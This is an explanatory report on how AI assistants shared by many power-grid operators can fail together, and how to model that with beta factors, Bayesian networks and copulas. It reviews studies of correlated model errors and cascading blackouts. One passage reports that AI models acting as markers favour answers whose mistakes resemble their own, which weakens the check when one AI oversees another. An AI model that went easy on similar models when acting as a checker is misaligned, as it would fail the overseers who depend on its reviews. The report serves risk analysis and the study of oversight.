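Shorthill and colleagues face the same shortage with nuclear software, and they estimate β by scoring a system's defences. One older method rates 19 defences, each from 0 for strong to 1 for weak, and multiplies the scores. A single good score can then outweigh 18 very poor ones. For example, if 18 defences score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, β is 0.083. Shorthill and colleagues therefore prefer a method that adds weighted scores for eight factors, including diversity, testing and safety culture. For hardware, this method gives a β between 0.001 and 0.3. They raised the upper limit to 0.999 for software, because identical copies can share nearly all their failures, and gave more weight to diversity and to the ways people introduce faults.

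They also let one component belong to several groups, each with its own β. Suppose all ten grid operators share an assistant, with a β of 0.1, and four of them also share a weather feed, with a β of 0.2. For those four, 30 per cent of failures come from shared causes, and the chance of three or more outages rises to about 0.003. The method is easy to apply, but it assumes that all components have the same total failure probability. A component's β values can also add up to more than 1, and the analyst then has to scale them down.

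The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that uncertainties in common-cause modelling could also lead to overestimates of the danger in some cases. Ma and colleagues describe a related worry about applying factors estimated within one reactor unit to equipment in different units, where the shared influences are probably weaker. Ten separate grid companies, with different staff and procedures, may resemble the separate units more than they resemble two pumps in one room. A risk score based only on the software would leave out those differences in staff and procedures.

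### A Bayesian network for the storm

Ma and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of digital failure that people tend to lump together: redundant copies of the same software failing together, and a single digital system failing and taking several other components down with it. They argue that analysts should represent the second kind explicitly in the logic of the risk model rather than through a factor like β. For example, if ten operators all call one hosted assistant and it gives them all the same wrong answer, an analyst can model this as one failure with ten consequences.

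A Bayesian network is a convenient way to draw it. Each variable is a node. An arrow runs from a "parent" to a "child" if the child's probability depends directly on the parent, and each node has a table that gives its probability for every state of its parents. The probability of any complete state of the system is then a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

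For the storm, one parent node, W, represents wrong advice, with arrows to ten outage nodes. The network needs three numbers instead of 1,023: P(W) = 0.1, P(outage | W) = 0.1, and P(outage | not W) = 0. These reproduce the shared-advice column of the table. Three numbers are enough because we assume that, once we know whether the advice was wrong, learning of an outage in one region doesn't change the probability of outages in the others.

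The network can also incorporate evidence during a storm. If one region loses power, the advice must have been wrong (W), because this simplified example has no other cause of outages. The chance of an outage in each remaining region then rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Safe outcomes are weaker evidence, so if three regions keep power, the probability that the advice was wrong falls only from 0.1 to about 0.075.

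An analyst can also redraw the network to test a remedy. If five operators switch to a second supplier whose errors are independent of the first's, the network has two parent nodes with five children each, and the chance of three or more outages drops from 0.0070 to 0.0022. That independence may not hold in practice, since *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* found that agents built on different vendors' models still tended to fail together.

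Another common remedy is to ask several copies of a model and take the majority answer. *More Agents, More Reliable* (2026) studies this with a Bayesian network that, like the beta factor, separates shared failures from independent ones. A shared failure makes all three copies wrong, and otherwise they fail independently. Using the storm's figures, suppose one operator consults three copies, each wrong with probability 0.1. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability 0.028, so the vote removes most of the risk. If half of each copy's errors come from a shared cause, the probability is 0.057, and if all of them do, the vote is no better than a single copy. The calculation is slightly pessimistic, because two copies may be wrong about different parts of the answer, in which case the vote would still be right. But the rule that combines the answers can also fail,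 and adding copies doesn't prevent that.

Shared causes can also interact, which can make even the average wrong. All ten regions are in the same storm. Suppose one storm in ten is severe. If an operator accepts wrong advice, an outage follows with probability 0.95 in a severe storm and 0.45 in a milder one, which still averages 0.5. Now suppose the assistant is wrong in every severe storm and in no other. Its error rate is still 0.1, so an analyst who estimated each step separately would still arrive at 0.01 per region. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.019. The chance of three or more outages is about 0.029, four times what it was with shared advice alone. A network gives the correct figures if the analyst includes arrows from storm severity to both the advice and the outages.

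That proviso is the method's main weakness. Touzet and colleagues call the arrangement of the arrows a strong assumption that can be difficult to validate fully. Large networks also take a lot of work to fill in. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table with 1,024 rows, and few experts could say what distinguishes one row from the next.

### Why the network cannot contain a loop

In a standard Bayesian network, no path of arrows may lead back to its starting point, because the product formula gives a proper set of probabilities only if the variables can be ordered so that every parent comes before its children.

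The formula can fail when arrows run in both directions between two regions. Suppose each region has a 0.5 chance of an outage if the other is out and a 0.01 chance if the other has power. Multiplying these probabilities as the formula requires gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an outage in both, 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for an outage in the first alone, the same for the second alone, and 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 for no outage. These four outcomes cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.24. Dividing each by 1.24 corrects the total, but a region whose neighbour is out would then fail with probability 0.98 instead of the 0.5 that the analyst put in.

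The usual workaround is to give each moment its own nodes, so that no arrow points backwards in time. An event tree can similarly give each round of feedback its own steps. Jackson and colleagues consider time-indexed nodes technically feasible, but they warn that the number of parameters rises substantially, and the uncertainty with it. The restriction is not a problem for a shared cause, because the influence runs only from the assistant to the operators.

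### Copulas, or the same dependence with different tails

With a Bayesian network, the analyst has to decide what influences what. A copula is a way to model dependence without taking that decision. It is a function, C, that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one:

F(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Each Fᵢ describes one variable by itself, and the copula C describes all the dependence between the variables. Analysts can therefore estimate each Fᵢ from whatever data they have and choose C afterwards.

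Suppose each operator ranks its storms by how much they strain its grid, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the mildest. If an outage happens in the worst 1 per cent of storms, every operator has a 0.01 chance of an outage, whichever copula the analyst picks. The copula determines whether the worst storms for one operator are also the worst for the others.

A common measure of such dependence is Kendall's tau. Take two storms at random and ask two operators which was worse. Tau is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, so a tau of 0.5 means that they agree three times out of four. Many copulas can have this same value. The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the bell-shaped normal distribution. The Clayton copula, which for a tau of 0.5 and ten operators is

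C(u₁, …, u₁₀) = 1 / √(1/u₁² + … + 1/u₁₀² − 9),

ties the operators together most tightly in the worst storms. Turned upside down, it ties them most tightly in the mildest ones.

| Copula (tau is 0.5 except in the first row) | At least three outages | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00011 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Clayton, upside down | 0.0012 | below 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gaussian | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
| Clayton | 0.013 | 0.0032 |

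The Gaussian and Clayton copulas give almost the same probability of three or more outages, and the upside-down Clayton copula gives a tenth of that. For the loss of all ten regions, Clayton gives about 16 times the Gaussian probability, and the gap grows for rarer events. If one region has an outage, the chance that a given other region has one too is 0.71 with the Clayton copula, and it stays near 0.71 even for outages that happen once in ten thousand storms. With the Gaussian copula the chance is 0.27, and it falls towards zero as the events become rarer. Choosing the Gaussian copula therefore means assuming that the most extreme failures are nearly independent. Ordinary storms provide plenty of data about tau but very little about which copula holds in the worst 1 per cent.

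*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes using the Gaussian copula for AI risk. In each run of a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst draws a set of linked ranks from the copula and converts each into an outcome using that variable's own distribution. If AI changes how the variables move together, the analyst adjusts the correlations. This is reasonable for ordinary losses, but no correlation below 1 gives the Gaussian copula a tail like Clayton's.

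Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for systemic or cascading risks, including correlated failures across several AI agents, though they note that the right copula can be hard to select. The recommendation is more convincing for correlated failures than for cascades, because a copula describes how failures tend to occur together but not which failure causes which, or in what order. An analyst could use one to model the tendency of ten outages to coincide, but would have to guess a new copula to work out what happens when five operators change supplier.

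### The case for fewer parameters

All these tools need numbers that hardly anyone has, and the expert workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues gives reasons for restraint in using them. A risk model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise correlations, so five parameters give ten and ten parameters give 45. Most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues say that this is rarely justified, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. For example, an AI model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for helping the malware escape detection.

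Correlation between an analyst's uncertain estimates is different from correlation between outages, but it can distort a risk chain just as badly. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the analyst thinks an AI model is equally likely to be weak, with a 0.1 chance of success at each step, or strong, with a 0.5 chance. The average for each step is 0.3, and multiplying five of these averages gives 0.0024. But if the model is either weak at every step or strong at every step, the correct figure is the average of 0.1⁵ and 0.5⁵, which is 0.0156, more than six times as high. Assuming independence here makes the expected value too low, as well as distorting the tail.

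Uncertainty about the assistant's error rate also makes multiple outages among the ten operators more likely. If all ten face the same error rate, which is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, the chance of three or more outages is nearly three times the figure calculated by assuming independent outages, even if the errors within any one storm are independent.

Even so, the workshop's doubts are serious. Experts who struggle to estimate ten probabilities can't be expected to estimate 45 pairwise correlations too, and Jackson and colleagues warn that explicit dependence terms may introduce parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding the terms. Participants doubted that more detail is worth having when data are sparse, since it can give a false sense of accuracy, and there are no past catastrophes to validate the result against. They mainly discussed deliberate misuse, in cyberattacks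 and weapons, but data on AI failures in power grids are about as sparse.

This is a good argument against estimating 45 separate correlations, but a much weaker one against estimating a single correlation. Suppose an analyst of the ten operators knows only that β lies between 0.001 and 0.999, the full range that Shorthill and colleagues allow for software. The chance of three or more outages then lies between 0.00012 and 0.010. That eighty-fold range is uncomfortably wide, but leaving β out means setting it to zero, which gives 0.00011, a slightly more optimistic figure than even the low end of the range. Shorthill and colleagues also conclude that the best model for scarce data may be the one with the fewest parameters, and they choose a version of the beta factor on those grounds.

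Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement that analysts should run several simple models with different assumptions and compare the results. Even if the models give different estimates of a risk, the same remedy may work best in all of them, and where the results differ, analysts can see which assumption matters. The two models used here give different results for splitting the ten operators between two suppliers. In the shared-advice model, as shown above, splitting cuts the chance of three or more outages by about two-thirds. In the beta-factor model with β at 0.092, it nearly doubles that chance, from 0.0010 to 0.0019, because two shared events could now each black out five regions. It also makes the loss of all ten about a thousand times less likely. Whether to split therefore depends on whether a bad recommendation defeats nearly every control room that receives it or only one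 in ten, and on whether the country can tolerate losing five regions at once. The operators could investigate the first question by giving their own staff wrong advice in drills and counting how many accept it.

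## How strongly AI models have been found to fail together

An analyst who lets β range from 0.001 to 0.999 admits to knowing almost nothing about how often copies of a program fail together. Researchers have measured shared failures since the 1980s, first in programs that people wrote and more recently in language models, the text-producing AI behind most assistants. Nearly all of them find more shared failures than they would expect if the failures were independent. How many more depends heavily on how they define independence, and most of the AI evidence comes from exam questions and forecasts, which are fairly different from control-room work.

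### Separately written programs

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a thousand runs, two or more fail together in only about three runs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before it was run on a million random ones. Six versions never failed on the random cases, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or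 more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. Given the versions' individual failure rates, fewer than 130 joint failures would have been expected if the failures were independent.

The students were told not to discuss the project, yet versions from one university shared failures with versions from the other. Some of the mistakes were natural ones to make. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson noted that they had studied only one application and that N-version programming might still help, though less than expected in theory. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with AI. Five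 coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and these also had substantial failures in common.

A shared algorithm can also do harm without any sudden failure. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms each want one applicant. They choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. A firm can draw up its own list or use a more accurate one from a vendor that supplies the same list to every firm. Under fairly mild conditions, there are vendor lists for which each firm does better by using the list, whatever its rival does, even though both firms would hire better people if neither used it.

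In one example, two firms hire from three applicants worth 2, 1 and 0, and each firm can use its own ranked list or a vendor's. Each pair in the wrong order makes a firm's own list half as likely, so the best applicant comes top 57 per cent of the time. The vendor's list is slightly more accurate, with a factor of 0.46, and puts the best applicant top 60 per cent of the time. When both firms use their own lists, their hires are worth 1.241 each on average. If one firm switches to the vendor's list, its average rises to 1.277 and its rival's falls to 1.229. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both with 1.236. The loss is tiny in this example. It arises because the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the list its rival has already used, when a separate ranking would have served it better.

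This harm depends on competition for the same applicants. Grid operators in separate regions don't compete this way, and in the storm example, sharing an assistant didn't change the average number of outages. The later studies mainly took two things from Kleinberg and Raghavan: the concept of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, and the worry that models from different suppliers may behave like a single algorithm.

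### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models from a range of suppliers give the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. Across pairs of Hugging Face models, when both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent.

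Some pairs matched much more often than others. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate, and sharing a basic architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers allowed for company, architecture and size. Together, these factors explained about a third to three-fifths of the variation. In one unexplained case, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

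They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if every firm had chosen interviewees at random. This gap overstates the harm from shared error, because applicants who fit the job poorly ought to do badly at every firm.

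Models also tend to make the same mistakes on professional questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

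These percentages give the chance that two models make the *same* mistake when both are wrong. That matters when models vote, but none of the percentages can be used as β. Two grid operators can both lose power even if their assistants give different bad advice, so for them the important quantity is how often both assistants are wrong in the same storm.

### Correcting for accuracy

Measuring that is slightly awkward, because accurate models agree a lot simply by being right. Two independent assistants that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be both right or both wrong 82 per cent of the time. A measure called error consistency takes this out:

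κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two assistants were both right or both wrong 91 per cent of the time, κ would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. They would then both be wrong in 5.5 per cent of storms instead of 1 per cent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined κ to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to every option, not just its first choice. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers judged that difficulty wasn't driving the trend.

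Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and the markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. One Qwen marker judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. A grid operator who has a second AI review the first one's advice may therefore get much less protection than the second model's accuracy suggests.

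### What ten copies are worth

Suppose N forecasters have errors of equal variance, σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average forecast is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With independent forecasters it would be σ²/N. The effective number of independent forecasters is the number whose average would be just as variable:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters count as ten independent ones when ρ is 0 and as only one when ρ is 1. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.7, forecasters count as no more than 1.43 independent ones, however many there are.

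*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to a simulated market in which AI agents bet on which of two answers to a question was right. The agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. At that correlation, the paper reports, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / 7.3). A separate set of runs varied the number of copies.

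| Copies | Error correlation | Effective number | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 0.635 | 1.41 | 67.6% |
| 10 | 0.655 | 1.45 | 68.0% |
| 20 | 0.684 | 1.43 | 66.0% |
| 40 | 0.668 | 1.48 | 69.6% |

The effective numbers come from applying the formula to the measured correlations, so their fit doesn't confirm anything. The accuracy column is better evidence, since forty copies were no more accurate than one. The agents watched the market price, but that can't explain much of the correlation, because Llama copies that answered alone still had a correlation of 0.59.

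Much of the correlation seems to come from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models with published versions from before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Giving ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Between models from different families it was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that testing models on popular misconceptions may inflate all these figures. The models were also small and far less capable than those that companies sell today.

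The figure of 0.40 can at least show how much a second supplier might reduce the risk in the storm example. There, moving five operators to an assistant with independent errors removed about two-thirds of the risk of three or more outages. If the two assistants' errors instead have a correlation of 0.40, both are wrong in 4.6 per cent of storms and exactly one is wrong in 10.8 per cent. The chance of three or more outages is then about 0.0042, so the second supplier removes only about 40 per cent of the risk.

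However, the effective number is a poor guide to the worst nights because it depends only on the correlation between pairs. The shared-advice and beta-factor models of the storm both have an effective number of 5.5, but they give very different probabilities of losing all ten regions.

### Forecasts and rough estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. However, the usual formula gives 1.18 (3 /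 2.54) for three models, and 1.3 is the limit for an unlimited number of models at this correlation.

The correlation of 0.77 is hard to interpret because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. If two programs independently picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. The three models may well have a lot in common, but 0.77 is weak evidence of it. Spiro contrasts the figure with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is a fair comparison only if those numbers were calculated the same way.

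In the same paper's results, human forecasters on the site had overestimated much the same kinds of events before ChatGPT appeared as the models did later, with a correlation of 0.87 across topics. This is only a hint, because there were just five topics. If it holds up, control-room staff who check a model's advice may share some of its blind spots, because the model learned from what people wrote.

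*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.83, for 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. A few questions with enormous answers inflated it, and more robust methods gave 0.64 to 0.67. The correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after adjusting for the tendency of errors to vary with the size of the quantity, so in this study the shared true answers do not explain most of it. Removing questions with suspect answer keys, which could make every model look wrong at once, made little difference. Unlike in the data of Kim and colleagues, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, so buying from a different family may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

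### Choosing models that differ

If the supplier's name is an unreliable guide, a buyer needs another way to tell which models will fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried file compression. Two texts with patterns in common shrink more when a program compresses them together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, the distance between x and y is

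(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

They calculated this for 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. They then subtracted what would be expected from the same texts with their characters scrambled, which left the differences in how the models order and structure their text.

Pairs that differed more in this way shared fewer wrong answers on each of ten benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 when accuracy and the meaning of the responses were held fixed. When structure was held fixed, pairs that differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers, and if anything shared slightly more. So two assistants can look quite different to a reader and still tend to fail together.

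Combining diverse models also brought only a modest practical gain. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible teams of five models and took the 200 most diverse for each benchmark. By majority vote, these teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for other teams of similar ability. The number of questions that all five models got wrong was only about 0.4 per 100 lower. The researchers suspect there is little diversity to exploit because developers use similar data and methods.

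### What counts as independent

Suppose two independently built assistants are each wrong in 5 per cent of ordinary storms and 55 per cent of severe ones, and one storm in ten is severe. Within each kind of storm, their errors are independent. Each is wrong in 10 per cent of storms overall, so multiplying the two rates suggests that both will be wrong in 1 per cent of storms. They are actually both wrong in 3.25 per cent, which gives a correlation of 0.25. Whether an analyst considers these assistants a monoculture depends on whether the analyst expects severe storms to be harder for every assistant.

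Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection to the whole line of research, including some of their own. (Garg worked on the study of matching wrong answers, and Raghavan on the hiring model.) They went back to the Helm and Hugging Face data with a baseline from educational testing, in which the chance that model j gets question i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

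Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option had its own fitted values, so a tempting wrong option counts as a form of difficulty. When every question was assumed to have the same difficulty, the models showed plenty of excess correlation. When difficulty could vary, the excess shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

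This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which appeared nearly uncorrelated. The correlation returned as they added other companies' models. They also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however similar the models, some set of hidden factors makes the models independent once those factors are known. A flexible enough baseline can therefore make any monoculture look like a group of independent models.

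In the Hugging Face dataset, the models fell into clusters that matched their developers and families better than any subject speciality, so there is some monoculture. In the Helm dataset, the models are too similar to tell whether there is.

The choice of baseline matters less to an operator's immediate risk than it may seem. If two assistants are both wrong in 3.25 per cent of storms, the outages coincide whether those storms are hard to handle or the assistants share a flaw. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their 27 programs. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because a second supplier helps if the flaw is peculiar to the first but does little if every model on the market fails in severe storms.

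The objection matters more when someone applies a correlation measured in one setting to another. If only one storm in a hundred is severe, the same two assistants have a correlation of about 0.05 instead of 0.25, although neither assistant has changed. A correlation measured on a benchmark full of hard questions could mislead for the same reason. The finding that better models make more similar mistakes is also open to doubt, because the few questions that strong models still get wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong answers. Goel and colleagues found that difficulty had little effect, but they compared harder questions with easier ones and did not estimate a difficulty for each answer. The evidence that some pairs of models are more alike than others is stronger, because every pair answers the same questions.

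### When the data are missing

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines mathematically how far developers can remove shared errors by training several models on a single dataset instead of training just one. It finds that this depends on where the errors come from.

Suppose one storm in 1,000 brings a rare kind of ice, and ten developers train assistants on the same archive of 1,000 storms. There is a 37 per cent chance that the archive contains no such storm, in which case none of the ten assistants can learn from it what to do, however often the developers retrain them. In general, if a fraction p of cases is of the rare kind, an archive of m cases contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. An archive of 5,000 storms would lower the chance to 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, pushing the chance of joint failure below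 γ requires an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). Ten separate archives of 1,000 storms would have only a one in 22,000 chance of all missing the rare ice, but a single archive of 10,000 storms would have the same chance of missing it, so the benefit comes from the extra data.

Other errors come from chance events in training, such as the random values a model starts with, and here retraining does help. Let q be the chance that a single model gets a particular case wrong, and let s be the largest chance that its prediction changes when the developer swaps the dataset but keeps the same random choices. If q is below a half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √s of datasets, the chance that k retrained models are all wrong is at most

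(2q + √s)ᵏ

With q = 0.1 and s = 0.01, three models are all wrong with probability at most 0.027, for at least nine datasets in ten. But training methods this stable need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to split the data among a few models. Their results are for yes-or-no classification and do not settle what happens when developers all start from the same pretrained model, as many now do.

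### Evidence from infrastructure

There is no known measurement of how often AI systems fail together on grid control, water treatment or transport tasks. The closest studies cover only parts of the problem. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes hypothetical hospitals whose drug-dosing models make similar errors because they are built from similar public data. *LUMINA* (2026) tests models that approximate optimal power flow, the calculation that sets generators to meet demand cheaply within the grid's limits. Errors tended to be larger at points of the grid with more connections, with a correlation of 0.51. If most models are less accurate at the same highly connected points, they may well fail together there, but this result does not measure whether they do.

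Weather forecasting is the case closest to infrastructure, because grid operators rely on forecasts to prepare for storms. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten AI weather models, all trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. It splits the models' squared error into a part common to all ten and a part specific to each, then calculates the common part's share of the total. Under the assumptions behind the effective-number formula, this share equals 1/N_eff, so it would be 0.1 for ten independent models and 1 for ten identical ones. A utility could calculate the same share for control-room assistants by replaying its archived storms to several of them, though it would need to include many severe storms, which are the rarest in its archive.

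## Cascading failure: one failure bringing on the next

Correlation determines how often several regions lose power at the start of a storm. An outage can then start a cascade by overloading other regions or cutting off something they need. In *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, Dobson points out that cascades are dangerous because each failure weakens the system, making further failures more and more likely.

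In a cascade, the first outage helps to cause the second, so preventing the first would have made the second less likely. If the second would have been just as likely, the two outages only had a cause in common. The two processes can also combine, as when a shared cause produces several outages at once and those outages then cause others.

### Three ways for a failure to spread

The best-known mechanism is overload. Suppose the main lines in each of the ten regions carry 100 units of power bound for other parts of the country and can carry up to 130. If one region's lines go out, the other nine have to carry the same 1,000 units, or about 111 each. After two outages, the remaining eight carry 125 each. After a third, the remaining seven would have to carry about 143 each, which is over their limit. Overloaded lines heat up and sag into trees, so automatic switches called relays disconnect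 them, and the grid collapses.

A failure can also remove something that another system needs. When a region loses power, its phone masts run on batteries for perhaps four hours. After that, repair crews can't phone the control room, which prolongs the outage. The delay can mislead people, because the phones work normally until the batteries run out.

The last mechanism is bad information. The meters in a region without power stop reporting, and a forecasting program might read the missing values as zero demand. If software in the neighbouring regions acts on that forecast without anyone checking it, it may shut down generators that those regions are about to need. The first outage creates the bad data, so this case differs from that of ten assistants that share a flaw from the start.

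### Four kinds of interdependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly set out the standard classification of these links in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). A Penn State World Campus course on health care systems reproduces their definitions.

- *Physical*: each system needs the material output of the other. A railway delivers coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity.
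- *Cyber*: a system's state depends on information that reaches it through computer and communication networks, as when a computerised control system runs a power grid.
- *Geographic*: one local event can disturb several systems because they are close together. A power line and a fibre-optic cable may hang under the same bridge.
- *Logical*: the systems affect each other in some other way, often through human decisions. Cheap petrol, for example, brings more holiday traffic onto the roads.

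Overload and the loss of an input are mostly physical interdependencies, and bad data is a cyber one. Geographic interdependence differs from the rest because neither system influences the other. Damage to the bridge cuts both cables, but cutting one cable would not affect the other. In this report's terms, the damage is a common cause, not a cascade. An AI model shared by ten operators has much the same role as the bridge, although the operators may be hundreds of kilometres apart. A map of the pipes, wires and data links between the operators would not show that they share a model.

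### Correlation decides how often a cascade starts

If a third outage brings down the whole grid, the chance of losing all ten regions is the chance that a storm starts with three or more outages. As calculated earlier, that is one storm in 8,800 with independent operators and one in 142 with shared advice.

| Per storm | Independent operators | Shared advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average outages before any cascade | 0.1 | 0.1 |
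| Chance of a cascade | 0.00011 | 0.0070 |
| Average outages including the cascade | 0.101 | 0.148 |

Without a cascade, adding up the ten separate chains gave the right average but the wrong tail. With a cascade, the sum of 0.1 is still nearly the right average for independent operators, but it is about a third too low for operators with shared advice. Cascades also make spare capacity more valuable. If each region's lines could carry 145 units instead of 130, the grid would survive a third outage, and with shared advice a cascade would start in about one storm in 780.

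Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, found a similar effect in far more detailed simulations. Grid operators must ensure that no single failure can start a cascade, a rule known as N-1 security, so a cascade needs at least two nearly simultaneous failures. For a model of the Polish grid, Clarfeld and colleagues multiplied the probability of each dangerous combination of two or three line failures by the amount of power customers would lose, then added up the results. The total was 0.0394 when failures were independent. When they used a Gaussian copula to correlate the failures of nearby lines, with a correlation of at most 0.15 that faded with distance, the total rose to 0.2293, nearly six times as much. In a model of the western US grid, it rose more than fourfold.

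Correlation also changed which combinations of failures mattered. In the Polish model, triple failures contributed less than 1 per cent of the risk when failures were independent, so an analyst could reasonably have left them out. At the highest correlation, they contributed about 9 per cent, and in the western US model 16 to 24 per cent. These figures are only illustrative because the simulations gave every line the same failure rate and used an invented map of Poland. The Gaussian copula may also understate the contribution of triple failures, because it treats the most extreme failures as nearly independent.

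Real outages are also correlated at the start. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, analysed 14 years of records from a large North American utility with 614 lines. Two lines failed together at the start of 8.4 per cent of events. If lines had failed independently, this would have happened in at most 0.2 per cent. In more than half of these double outages, the two lines met at a single substation, compared with 2 per cent of pairs picked at random in proportion to how often each line fails. A likely reason is that the switches in some substations disconnect two lines in response to one fault.

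Double outages led to further outages in 25 per cent of cases when the lines did not meet, compared with 16 per cent when they were connected. This could matter for AI, because a shared assistant can mislead control rooms that are far apart. Storms may explain part of the difference, because double outages of unconnected lines were more common in bad weather, when outages of every kind are more frequent.

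### Why an event tree cannot list the paths

The Polish model has 2,896 lines and transformers, which form 4,191,960 pairs. Clarfeld and colleagues simulated every pair and found that 540 started a cascade. Checking all of the just over four billion triples would take 128 years at one simulation a second. The researchers estimated that about 64,000 triples are dangerous. To find examples without checking every triple, they removed 80 random lines at once, repeating this with new sets until one caused a blackout, which usually took only a few tries. They then looked for a random half of those 80 lines that still caused a blackout, and kept shrinking the set until only a few lines were left.

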